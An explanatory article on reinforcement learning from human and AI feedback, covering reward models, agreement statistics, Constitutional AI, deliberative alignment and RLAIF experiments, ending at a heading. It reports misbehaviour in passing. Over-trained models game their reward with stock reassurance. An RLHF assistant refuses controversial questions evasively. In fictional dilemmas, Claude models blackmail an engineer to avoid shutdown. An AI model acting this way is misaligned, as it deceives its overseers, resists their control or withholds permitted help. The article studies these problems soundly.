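# AI Feedback: From Harmlessness Labels to General-Purpose Language-Model Judges

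## Human feedback, AI feedback and how agreement is measured

AI feedback is the use of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to pick the better of two outputs or rate a single one. A model used this way is called a judge, and developers use its verdicts to train and evaluate other language models. The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people give the verdicts. In 2022, Anthropic published Constitutional AI, a method in which a model labels answers for harmlessness using written principles. The paper also named the wider procedure reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

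### RLHF in three steps

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions, usually because developers have trained it on example answers that people wrote. The first step is to collect comparisons. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), labelers read a Reddit post and picked the better of two candidate summaries. Each choice is a preference label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to general instructions. Its roughly 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, which makes collecting comparisons much faster because a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons.

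The second step turns the comparisons into a reward model, a model that gives any output a score. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two outputs, and $r(x,y)$ for the score. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts two scores into the probability that a labeler prefers the first output:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

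Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss small, averaged over all comparisons, where $y_w$ is the output the labeler chose and $y_l$ the one the labeler rejected:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen output two points above the other one and 2.13 if it scores it two points below, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that the formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the loss. A reward of 7 therefore can't be interpreted by itself, and Stiennon and colleagues had to set the zero point themselves, shifting the scores until the human-written summaries averaged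 0.

In the third step the policy, meaning the model under training, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward that Stiennon and colleagues used has a second term:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares how likely the policy is to write $y$ with how likely the starting model was. The penalty grows as the policy drifts from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it counts. The logarithm of the fraction, averaged over the policy's own answers, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, so the term is usually called the KL penalty. It is needed because the reward model learned from outputs much like the starting model's. Its scores are unreliable for very different outputs, and training the policy to maximize the score favors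 outputs that are scored too high. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Liu and colleagues warn that a reward model that predicts new comparisons well can still be a poor training target, because optimization changes which outputs it has to score.

### Where an AI label can enter

The obvious place to use AI feedback is in the reward model's training data. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a text and two candidate responses, asked which was better, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" and "2". Probabilities such as 0.6 and 0.4 form a soft label, whereas a hard label would record only the preferred response. The reward model then trains on these soft labels, and the third step is unchanged.

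A judge's score can also be the reward itself. Lee and colleagues tried this too. They dropped the reward model and had a language model rate each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, taking the average of the ten possible scores weighted by their probabilities,

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

and rescaling it to run from −1 to 1. The attraction is that a reward model goes stale: it learned from the policy's early outputs, and the policy keeps moving. The price is a call to the judge for every training answer. Where a program can check the result, as with the final answer to a math problem or code that has tests, developers can reward the check and need no AI label at all.

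The remaining use of these verdicts is evaluation, where developers use them to see which of two models did better, not to change either model. They often pool thousands of verdicts into a leaderboard, again with the Bradley-Terry formula, but now to compare models instead of outputs. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) expects evaluation to remain the larger use because far more people evaluate models than train them. A flaw in a judge does less harm in evaluation, where it may mislead people who read the leaderboard, than in training, where the policy gets thousands of chances to learn to exploit it.

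Developers had three reasons to want AI feedback, and the most obvious is cost. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and of an AI label at under a cent. Lee and colleagues had earlier estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI label. The second reason is speed. To get labels they trusted, Stiennon and colleagues trained each labeler, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout the project, whereas an AI judge needs only a prompt. The third reason is that some work is hard for people to check. Stiennon and colleagues noted that a summarizer's invented facts are easy to spot, but expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous. The lower cost of AI judges doesn't show whether they catch mistakes that a hurried labeler misses.

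Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and a lot of bias. The difference matters because collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove a bias that every label shares.

### Three yardsticks called "human judgment"

Claims that a judge "matches human judgment" can refer to different things. Often they mean that the judge agrees with the preferences of crowdworkers or contractors. Ouyang and colleagues described their model as trained to match the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than broader "human values." Labelers' preferences may also differ from what researchers intend to capture. Stiennon and colleagues took extra care with labelers because an earlier summarization project had produced summaries that its labelers rated highly but its researchers thought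 were fairly poor.

Other studies compare the judge's verdicts with an expert's, such as a physician's view of whether medical advice is sound. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, collected 13 studies that report how often judges and experts agreed, with rates from 66% to 96%. Some tasks have an objectively correct answer, so the judge can be scored against that instead of someone's opinion.

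Judges that do well on one measure of agreement can do badly on another. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences between chatbots' answers to open-ended questions, and on JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on preferences but twentieth on correctness, while Minimax M2.7 ranked seventeenth on preferences and fifth on correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked near the top on both, so a judge can do well on both, but the preference results would have been a poor basis for choosing a mid-ranking judge for mathematics.

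### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand and easy to inflate, because two raters who both say "acceptable" most of the time will agree often even if neither looks at the answers. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each verdict. With two verdicts, if one rater says "acceptable" with frequency $p$ and the other with frequency $q$, then $p_e = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

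Suppose a person and a judge each assess 1,000 answers and agree on 850. How good that is depends on the mix of verdicts.

| | Both verdicts equally common | Both raters say "acceptable" 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "acceptable" | 425 | 825 |
| Both say "unacceptable" | 425 | 25 |
| They disagree | 150 | 150 |
| Raw agreement | 85% | 85% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.17 |

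In the right-hand column, the person rejected 100 answers, and the judge also rejected 25 of them. A judge that approved every answer would have higher raw agreement, at 90%, but a kappa of 0.

Real data can be more lopsided than this. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared the stages at which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models failed when making commercial recommendations. The two sets of labels matched in 95.1% of 7,763 cases, but about 96% of the failures in each set were in the first stage, so chance agreement was 93.0% and kappa was 0.29.

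Researchers disagree about how to interpret such numbers. *Divergent Recommendations* treats the low kappa as the less misleading figure. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, reports a judge with a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation and −0.01 on another. It attributes the second figure largely to rarity, since a few disagreements can push kappa below zero when there are hardly any violations. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for deliberately skewed data and reports raw agreement and two alternative coefficients. One of these, PABAK, equals $2p_o - 1$ when there are two possible verdicts. It would be 0.70 in both columns of the table, and so would hide the 75 bad answers that the judge let through. Kappa does reflect them, but a low value can mean either that the judge is poor or that the sample has too few violations to test it. The counts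 are more useful than either coefficient, especially the number of rare cases and how many of them the judge caught.

Agreement figures can also be misleading when they treat ties differently. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report 85% raw agreement for Gemini 3.1 Pro and a kappa of 0.51, but the raw figure excludes every pair that people called a tie, while kappa includes them. They attribute the gap to chance, which can't explain all of it. If "A", "B" and "tie" were equally common, chance agreement would be one third and 85% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.77.

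### Ranking systems and judging single answers

When the aim is to compare models, researchers often ask only whether the judge puts them in the same order as people do. Spearman's rank correlation is a common measure. For $n$ systems, with $d$ the difference between a system's two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. If a judge swaps two neighbors among five systems, the correlation is 0.90.

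A judge can rank two systems correctly and still get many individual verdicts wrong. Suppose people prefer system A's answer to system B's on 60% of prompts, and a judge gets 30% of its verdicts wrong at random. It will pick A on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of prompts, which is enough to put A first reliably over a few thousand prompts.

This only works if the errors favor neither side. Suppose a judge prefers something B does, such as writing long answers, and errs on 30% of the prompts where A is better but only 10% of those where B is better. It is wrong on 22% of prompts overall, which makes it the more accurate judge, yet it picks A only 46% of the time and so ranks the systems wrongly. Testing more prompts would only make that wrong result look more certain. A high rank correlation is therefore decent evidence that a judge can compare systems like the ones tested, but much weaker evidence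 that its individual verdicts are good enough to use as training rewards.

### How often people agree with each other

People often disagree about which of two responses is better, so no judge can agree with all of them. Ouyang and colleagues found that the labelers who produced their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while a second group who produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. In the summarization work, researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with labelers 77% of the time. A judge that agrees with a labeler on 75% of comparisons is therefore doing about as well as another labeler would. If a judge is reported to reach 95%, someone may have removed the hard cases first.

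A judge can agree with human labelers more often than they agree with each other without having any more insight than they do. Suppose each labeler independently gives the majority's verdict with probability $a$. Two labelers then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, which is 73% when $a$ is about 0.84. A judge that always gave the majority's verdict would match any one labeler 84% of the time, simply because it removes the noise in individual verdicts. The comparison is also fair only if both rates use the same items and treat ties the same way.

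When questions have objectively correct answers, the ceiling is 100% again. If two people disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so a judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other may just be making the same mistakes they do.

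## Harmlessness labels generated from written principles

Anthropic trained an assistant with RLHF on crowdworkers' labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the assistant became evasive. It often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could keep giving canned refusals for the rest of the conversation. The crowdworkers had rewarded this behavior because refusals are harmless. In *Constitutional AI* (December 2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the human harmlessness labels with labels from a language model that applied short written principles. People still supplied the helpfulness labels.

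Bai and colleagues also wanted to state the training goal in a page of principles that anyone could read, because nobody can work it out by reading tens of thousands of preference labels. Developers can also change the goal quickly by writing a new sentence, without another round of human labeling. Bai and colleagues called their list a constitution, partly to emphasize that every developer chooses some set of principles, even if it stays hidden. They admitted that they wrote theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way and thought a wider group of people should redo it.

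### Critique, revision and fine-tuning

The method starts with a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, so it goes along with many harmful requests. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then instruct the same model to identify what is harmful in that answer, and it writes in its critique that this would invade the neighbor's privacy and might be illegal. Finally, they instruct it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises against hacking.

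The rewrite has the same format as the original answer, so the procedure can run again. Bai and colleagues ran it four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 pairs of instructions at random. Many of the pairs address harm in general. Others address misogyny, suitability for young children, or whether the answer sounds like something a sensitive friend or therapist might say. The model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, so they added worked examples to the prompt.

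The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, the model first suggested taking small items such as candy and gum. Its first revision advised against stealing and mentioned food banks. In its second critique, the model called that answer perfect, and in its fourth, it said that all the talk of illegality might be too intense for young children. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated even when the revisions were good. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, small models did worse but large ones did about as well. The researchers kept the critiques to make the model's reasoning more transparent, although an inaccurate critique doesn't reliably explain why the revision improved.

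They then fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds. The revisions covered 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of these, and a language model had written the rest. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary helpful answers to 135,296 prompts that crowdworkers had written. Crowdworkers judged the resulting model less harmful than the helpful-only model but more harmful than the one trained on human harmlessness labels. This first stage mainly gives reinforcement learning a better starting point.

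### From a principle to a soft label

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each of the 182,831 harmful prompts. A separate feedback model, the judge, receives the conversation, the answers marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from a second list of 16. Under one principle, the judge must choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say." Under another, it must choose the answer that sounds more like Martin Luther King Jr. or Mahatma Gandhi. Three of the 16 principles mention helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so the AI labels are not purely about harm.

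The prompt stops just before the judge would name a letter. The researchers read off the probability of each option and rescale the two to sum to 1:

$$p = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})}$$

This $p$ is the soft label. The reward model learns from it through a version of the loss given earlier that counts both possible winners, where $\Delta$ is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B:

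$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$, that is, when $\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The best lead is therefore 0.41 points for a label of 60%, 1.39 for 80% and 4.60 for 99%. A hard label sets $p$ to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart even if the judge barely preferred one answer.

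Soft labels are better than hard ones only if the judge's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Bai and colleagues found their judge reasonably well calibrated on their own test set, and suspected that this was why soft labels gave much better results.

Constitutional AI also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the judge writes out its reasoning before it chooses. It used the helpful-only model as the judge because that model reasons better in writing than a pretrained model does. The reasoning made larger judges more accurate but made their probabilities too extreme. By the time the judge picks a letter, it has usually already written which response is better, so that letter gets a probability near 1 even when the two responses are close. The uncertainty is now in which argument the judge happens to write.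 Sampling several arguments and averaging the results would recover some of that uncertainty, but would take several times as much compute per label.

The researchers took a simpler approach and clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Limits of 20% and 80% had helped slightly, and the tighter limits helped more. Without clamping, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses. Under the formula, the clamp reduces the largest target gap between two responses' scores from several points to 0.41, which may explain why it helped. Clamping doesn't restore the lost information. If nearly every raw probability is close to 0 or 1, nearly every clamped label is 40% or 60%, which shows which response was preferred but not how strongly, so the gain presumably came from a gentler reward rather than better labels.

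The reward model was then trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the AI supplied 57% of the labels. The rest of the procedure was ordinary RLHF. The abstract describes a list of principles as the only human oversight, but that is true only for harmlessness, because people also labeled the helpfulness data used to train the starting model. Bai and colleagues expected that developers could eventually drop the human helpfulness labels too, but did not try it.

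### A comparison with two standards

Before training anything, the researchers tested whether language models could recognize the better of two answers. Models already scored well over 90% on 221 comparisons from earlier work, so the researchers added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. On the combined 438, the largest judges approached the accuracy of a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that judges above 52 billion parameters would match it. Accuracy here means agreement with the researchers' own view of which answer is better. Some of the new pairs count the evasive answer as wrong, which probably lowered the reward model's score because it had learned from crowdworkers who preferred evasive answers.

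In a second check, models classified 254 conversations by whether the assistant had behaved harmfully. The researchers used only clear cases, which both the crowdworker involved and an independent reviewer had rated at the very top or bottom of the harmfulness scale.

The main test used Elo scores, which come from chess and work like the Bradley-Terry scores described earlier on a different scale:

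$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}$$

Crowdworkers held conversations in which two models answered each message, and picked the better answer. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. A lead of 100 Elo points means that people prefer the higher-scoring model 64% of the time. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI labels scored as more harmless than the models trained on human labels. Chain-of-thought labels made the policy slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

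The crowdworkers in this test, however, had a new instruction to choose between equally harmless answers by preferring one that engaged with the question and explained the objection over one that was evasive. The human-feedback baseline had learned from labels that Anthropic collected before this instruction existed, so its training had rewarded the evasive answers that this test penalized. Bai and colleagues report this mismatch and suspect it is why the baseline's harmlessness score fell late in training, as the model grew more evasive. The workforce had also changed, from Upwork and MTurk to Surge AI.

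The experiment therefore compares AI labels made to a new standard with human labels made to an old one, and it can't show how much of the gap is due to who did the labeling. To find that out, Anthropic would have had to pay people to label harmlessness again under the new instruction. One measure in the paper doesn't reward engagement in this way. A model trained on crowdworkers' ratings of harmfulness, from 0 to 4, scored answers to 64 prompts not used in training. By that measure, the baseline and the models trained on AI labels all became less harmful during training, which isn't evidence that AI labels are better than human ones. Lee and colleagues at Google later compared AI and human labels for harmlessness in their own experiment.

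The results do support the smaller claim that Anthropic changed its standard for a good refusal and trained a model to meet it without collecting new human harmlessness labels. In one sample, when asked why prisons are full of Black and Brown people, the baseline replied that it could not respond to this content, while the model trained on AI labels discussed racial disparities in arrests and sentencing.

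### Harshness and stock phrases

When trained for too long, the new models became overly harsh toward people who asked about harmful things and added stock reassurance to most answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for." When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one over-trained model rejected the idea and then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were. Even the sample answers from the chain-of-thought version have some of this tone. When a user asked whether Asians can be trusted, that version recommended therapy and becoming an equal opportunity employer.

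This is a mild form of reward hacking. A kind phrase fits almost any principle that calls for a thoughtful, friendly or respectful answer, so adding one is likely to raise the score whatever the question. Some of the vocabulary may have come from the revision-stage instruction about a sensitive friend or therapist.

Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage it, and in three of the 16 they published, they tell the judge to avoid choosing answers that are preachy, accusatory or condescending. They also found that drawing from many principles made the reward model more robust than using the same one for every label. They judged most of these fixes by reading outputs and published no measurements of how often the stock phrases appeared before and after.

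### A judge that reads the safety policy

In Constitutional AI, the judge is given the principles, and the model being trained learns only from the resulting labels. *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) criticizes this approach because the model has to infer the rules from examples. OpenAI instead taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety policies. It started with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data, and put the relevant policy in the prompt while the model wrote its reasoning and answer. OpenAI filtered the results using a reward model that was also given the policy. It then removed the policy from the prompts and fine-tuned on the remaining examples, so that the model would learn to recall the policy unaided.

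The same reward model then judged new answers during reinforcement learning. It scores each answer against the company's actual policy, whereas Anthropic's 2022 judge used a single sentence to pick the less harmful of two answers.

OpenAI says this pipeline needs no human-labeled answers. It reports that o1 resisted attempts to trick it into harmful answers better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also refused fewer harmless requests. The lower refusal rate matters because training with a judge that favored refusals in general would have made o1 resist more of these attempts but also refuse more harmless requests. However, these results cover the whole method, including the fine-tuning and the extra reasoning, and the announcement doesn't report how often the reward model's scores matched a person's reading of the same policy.

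Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, thinks the method works well for getting a model to follow a content policy but would be frightening as a main strategy for aligning more capable systems. He worries that the model judges its own outputs during training, with no human feedback until the end, so any flaw it starts with gets reinforced. A human check at the end would catch only the failures that people can recognize. OpenAI's diagram shows the reward model as separate from the policy, but the announcement leaves open how closely the two are related. The objection is weaker if the models are very different, but a judge from the same family could easily share the policy's blind spots.

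### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

Anthropic has used Constitutional AI on its Claude models since 2023. The early principles kept the 2022 format, as in this one from an Anthropic privacy notice: "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone's privacy." Developers can give such a sentence to a judge verbatim. In January 2026, the company replaced its list with a document of about 80 pages, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It keeps a few absolute prohibitions but mostly explains what Claude should weigh and why.

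Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules make violations easier to identify and that judgment is harder to predict and evaluate. AI labels have the same problem. Two people can usually agree on which of two answers reveals less private information, so they can check a judge's label, but they'll agree less often about which answer shows better judgment.

The argument in favor is that narrow rules can teach a model the wrong lesson. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the user, it might generalize to caring more about protecting itself than about the user. The 2022 model that sent users to therapy is a fair example of the problem.

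According to Anthropic's January announcement, Claude uses the constitution to generate several kinds of synthetic training data, including "rankings of possible responses," which are preference labels. In a March 2026 talk, Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's lead authors, spoke only for himself and described creating and grading training data as a more important use of the document than giving the model instructions. Sullivan's *A Q&A with Amanda Askell*, an interview with the other lead author, describes a two-step process in which the model reasons about which responses fit the constitution and reinforcement learning then moves its behavior toward them.

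The most detailed account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), includes a case where AI verdicts helped little. Anthropic had found that Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas, used a judge to keep only those in which the model did nothing unethical, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by the score of Anthropic's reward model worked even worse, and the researchers believe the reward model was poorly calibrated about what good behavior looks like in such settings.

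Rewriting worked much better. The researchers built a second dataset in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas, and had Claude rewrite each answer using the relevant part of the constitution. Training on it reduced misbehavior to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting step. The method resembles the 2022 revision stage but uses a far longer text. A model that is only told it did nothing wrong learns very little about why the alternative was wrong, while a rewritten answer can include the reasons. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic still needs a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

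*Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the mid-2026 release of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the models' training data and methods as undisclosed. Neither company's accounts report how many AI labels are used to train a current model or how often those labels match a person's. Anthropic's 2026 documents also don't specify whether people still provide the helpfulness labels.

### Safety labels against human raters

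Outside researchers publish agreement rates for judges they prompted themselves, not for the judges that developers train with. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini to label model outputs as hate speech or not. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two judges and three people rated the severity of safety failures in models' reasoning and final answers from 1 to 5. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked its judge whether a response was an instance of one specific violation. *IndicSafe* (2026) tested GPT-4o as a judge of outputs mostly in South Asian languages, using the labels safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous. *MHSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge with two mental health experts on whether a chatbot acting as a counselor had done harm.

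| Test | Items | Judge and human | Human and human |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hatebench*, original outputs | 7,838 | 86.4% | – |
| *Hatebench*, new outputs | 900 | 87.6% | – |
| *Chain of Risk*, reasoning | 80 | 84.7% | 80.9% |
| *Chain of Risk*, final answers | 80 | 86.7% | 84.3% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 90 | 86.7%, kappa 0.71 | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| *IndicSafe* | 3,000 | kappa 0.64 | – |
| *MHSafeEval* | 86–91 | 77.9–86.8%, kappa 0.33–0.39 | – |

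The raw agreement figures are similar, but the kappas differ. In *MHSafeEval*, 86.8% agreement and a kappa of at most 0.39 imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on at least 78% of the items, so one verdict must have been far more common than the other. The paper describes the alignment with experts as strong and concludes that the judge reliably detects harm that both experts see. That may be right, but a sample this lopsided provides little evidence of how well the judge handles the rarer verdict.

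*EUDAIMONIA* makes the best case for AI safety labels, since its judge did nearly as well as a second person on a narrow, clearly worded question. *Chain of Risk* reports that its judges agreed with people at least as often as people agreed with each other, but on 80 examples the gaps amount to two or three items. *IndicSafe* attributes many of its judge's disagreements to borderline cases, citing a rise in kappa when near misses, such as "ambiguous" for "unsafe," earn partial credit. But kappa rises only from 0.64 to 0.67, which leaves most of the disagreement unexplained.

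When labels are used to train a model, the direction of their errors matters as much as the error rate. In *Hatebench*, most mismatches on outputs from OPT, an older open model, were cases where the judge called the output hate speech and people did not. A policy trained on such labels would learn to avoid acceptable answers and return to the evasiveness that Constitutional AI was meant to correct. The judge also returned 124 labels on the new outputs that weren't among the permitted options, which the researchers had to resolve by hand.

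Judges also seem to be better at spotting some harms than others. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found them generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. The study had no correct answers to score against and measured only how consistent the verdicts were, but judges that contradict each other about the same answer can't all be right. The 2022 principles mostly name explicit harms such as toxicity, racism, sexism and crime. A judge would need to know something about investing to see how a confident recommendation to put a pension into one stock could violate any of them.

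## AI preference labels for helpfulness and summarization

Constitutional AI used AI labels only for harmlessness, and compared them with human labels made to an older standard. Lee and colleagues at Google ran the first direct comparison of RLAIF with RLHF in 2023 (revised in 2024). They took three existing datasets of paired answers with human labels, had a language model label the same pairs, and trained one policy on each set of labels. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and writing helpful or harmless replies in a conversation.

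### From a prompt to a trained policy

The judge was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model that could follow instructions but had not been trained with reinforcement learning. Its prompt began with a preamble about the task, sometimes followed by a few worked examples. The prompt then gave the text and the two candidate answers, and ended with a cue such as "Preferred Summary=", which the judge completed with 1 or 2. The short preamble asked only which summary was better. The detailed one read like a human labeler's instructions and defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. In a chain-of-thought version, the judge first wrote out its reasoning, which the researchers added to the prompt before asking for the verdict.

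Because the order of the answers can sway a judge, the researchers had it compare every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If the judge gives summary A 80% when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the soft label is 70%. If the judge gives 80% to whichever summary comes first, the label is 50%, and the reward model learns to score the two equally.

The reward model and the policy both started from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model than the judge. The reward model was trained on the soft labels, and the policy was then trained against it using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

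### What human evaluators preferred

For summaries and helpfulness, evaluators ranked several models' answers without ties. For harmlessness, they marked each answer as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe and therefore hard to rank. Three people assessed each of about 2,000 sets of answers. The baseline was the policy before reinforcement learning.

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
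|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless replies (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |
| Same, adjusted for length | 91% | 78% |

The differences on summaries and helpfulness aren't statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpfulness.

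Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, at just over 160 characters compared with 132. To adjust for this, Lee and colleagues modeled how preference depended on the ratio of the two lengths and estimated the win rate for summaries of equal length. The adjustment removed more than half of the lead over the baseline for both kinds of label, so the finding that they perform about equally is more reliable than the size of either improvement.

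The harmlessness result is the only clear win for AI labels. It is better evidence than the comparison in Constitutional AI, since both sets of labels here cover the same pairs. But the human labels came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, while different people evaluated the final policies. The AI labels may have matched the evaluators' idea of harm more closely than the crowdworkers' labels did. The human labels also seem to have been noisy, since a reward model trained on them predicted only 72.1% of held-out human labels for harmlessness, compared with 79.3% for summaries. A policy that refused every request would have a harmless rate near 100%, so this measure can't show whether the more harmless policy was also more useful.

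Lee and colleagues also read the summaries and found that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the age of a post's author, when the policy trained on AI labels did not. The latter sometimes wrote run-on sentences. In a blind test on 70 examples, neither policy did significantly better on accuracy, coverage or coherence.

### How much the judge's accuracy matters

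With the best prompt for each task, the judge agreed with the human labels on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness comparisons and 72.1% of harmlessness comparisons. Lee and colleagues compared the summarization figure with the 73–77% agreement between people in the original summarization project. This comparison favors the judge because they tested it only on summary pairs where the human labeler was highly confident, while the figure for people includes close calls. They did not filter the other two tasks this way, which may partly explain the lower agreement there.

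Larger judges agreed with people more often. On summaries, PaLM 2 Large agreed 78.0% of the time, Small 73.8% and Extra-Small 62.7%. Having the judge write out its reasoning usually raised agreement by about a point. Worked examples helped only with harmlessness, and on summaries, eight of them cut agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%. Averaging the verdicts from 16 sampled explanations also lowered agreement, to between 72.8% and 76.2%, possibly because random sampling produced worse explanations.

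It is less clear that a more accurate judge produces a better policy. Lee and colleagues trained two summarization policies on AI labels from different prompts. One set of labels agreed with human labels 76.1% of the time and the other 78.0%. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on the more accurate labels 59% of the time, or 55% after adjustment for length. But the reward model behind the worse policy predicted human labels better, with 77.9% accuracy against 74.2%.

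Another experiment suggests that label accuracy may matter little to the quality of the resulting policy. A policy trained on labels from Extra-Small, which had 62.7% agreement, still beat the baseline 68% of the time. Adjusted for length, its win rate was 59%, the same as with labels from the much larger judge. The weak judge may have done so well because a reward model can average out random errors over tens of thousands of labels. Whether or not that is the reason, a two-point gain in agreement is by itself a poor reason to expect a better policy.

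### The judge's score as the reward

Lee and colleagues call their version without a reward model, in which the judge's probability-weighted rating is the reward, direct RLAIF. Suppose the judge gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to ratings of 7, 8 and 9. Then

$$s = 0.5 \times 7 + 0.3 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 9 = 7.7$$

and a linear rescaling from the range 1 to 10 to the range −1 to 1 gives the reward:

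$$2 \times \frac{7.7 - 1}{9} - 1 \approx 0.49$$

The average rating carries more information than the most likely rating. If the judge assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to ratings of 7, 6 and 5, the most likely rating would be 7, but the average would be 6.3. Using the average as the score therefore rewards the policy for small improvements that don't change the most likely rating.

With Extra-Small as the judge, the direct method beat the baseline on 74% of summaries, compared with 68% for the ordinary method with the same judge. Evaluators who saw both preferred the direct method's summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that the ordinary method does worse because its reward model is an imperfect copy of the judge and becomes outdated as the policy changes. The direct method removes both problems at once, so the experiment can't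 show which mattered more.

On helpfulness, the same model served as both the judge and the starting policy, and the trained policy still beat the starting policy 66% of the time. A model can apparently pick out the better answer more reliably than it can produce one, at least at the start of training.

### Models that train on their own verdicts

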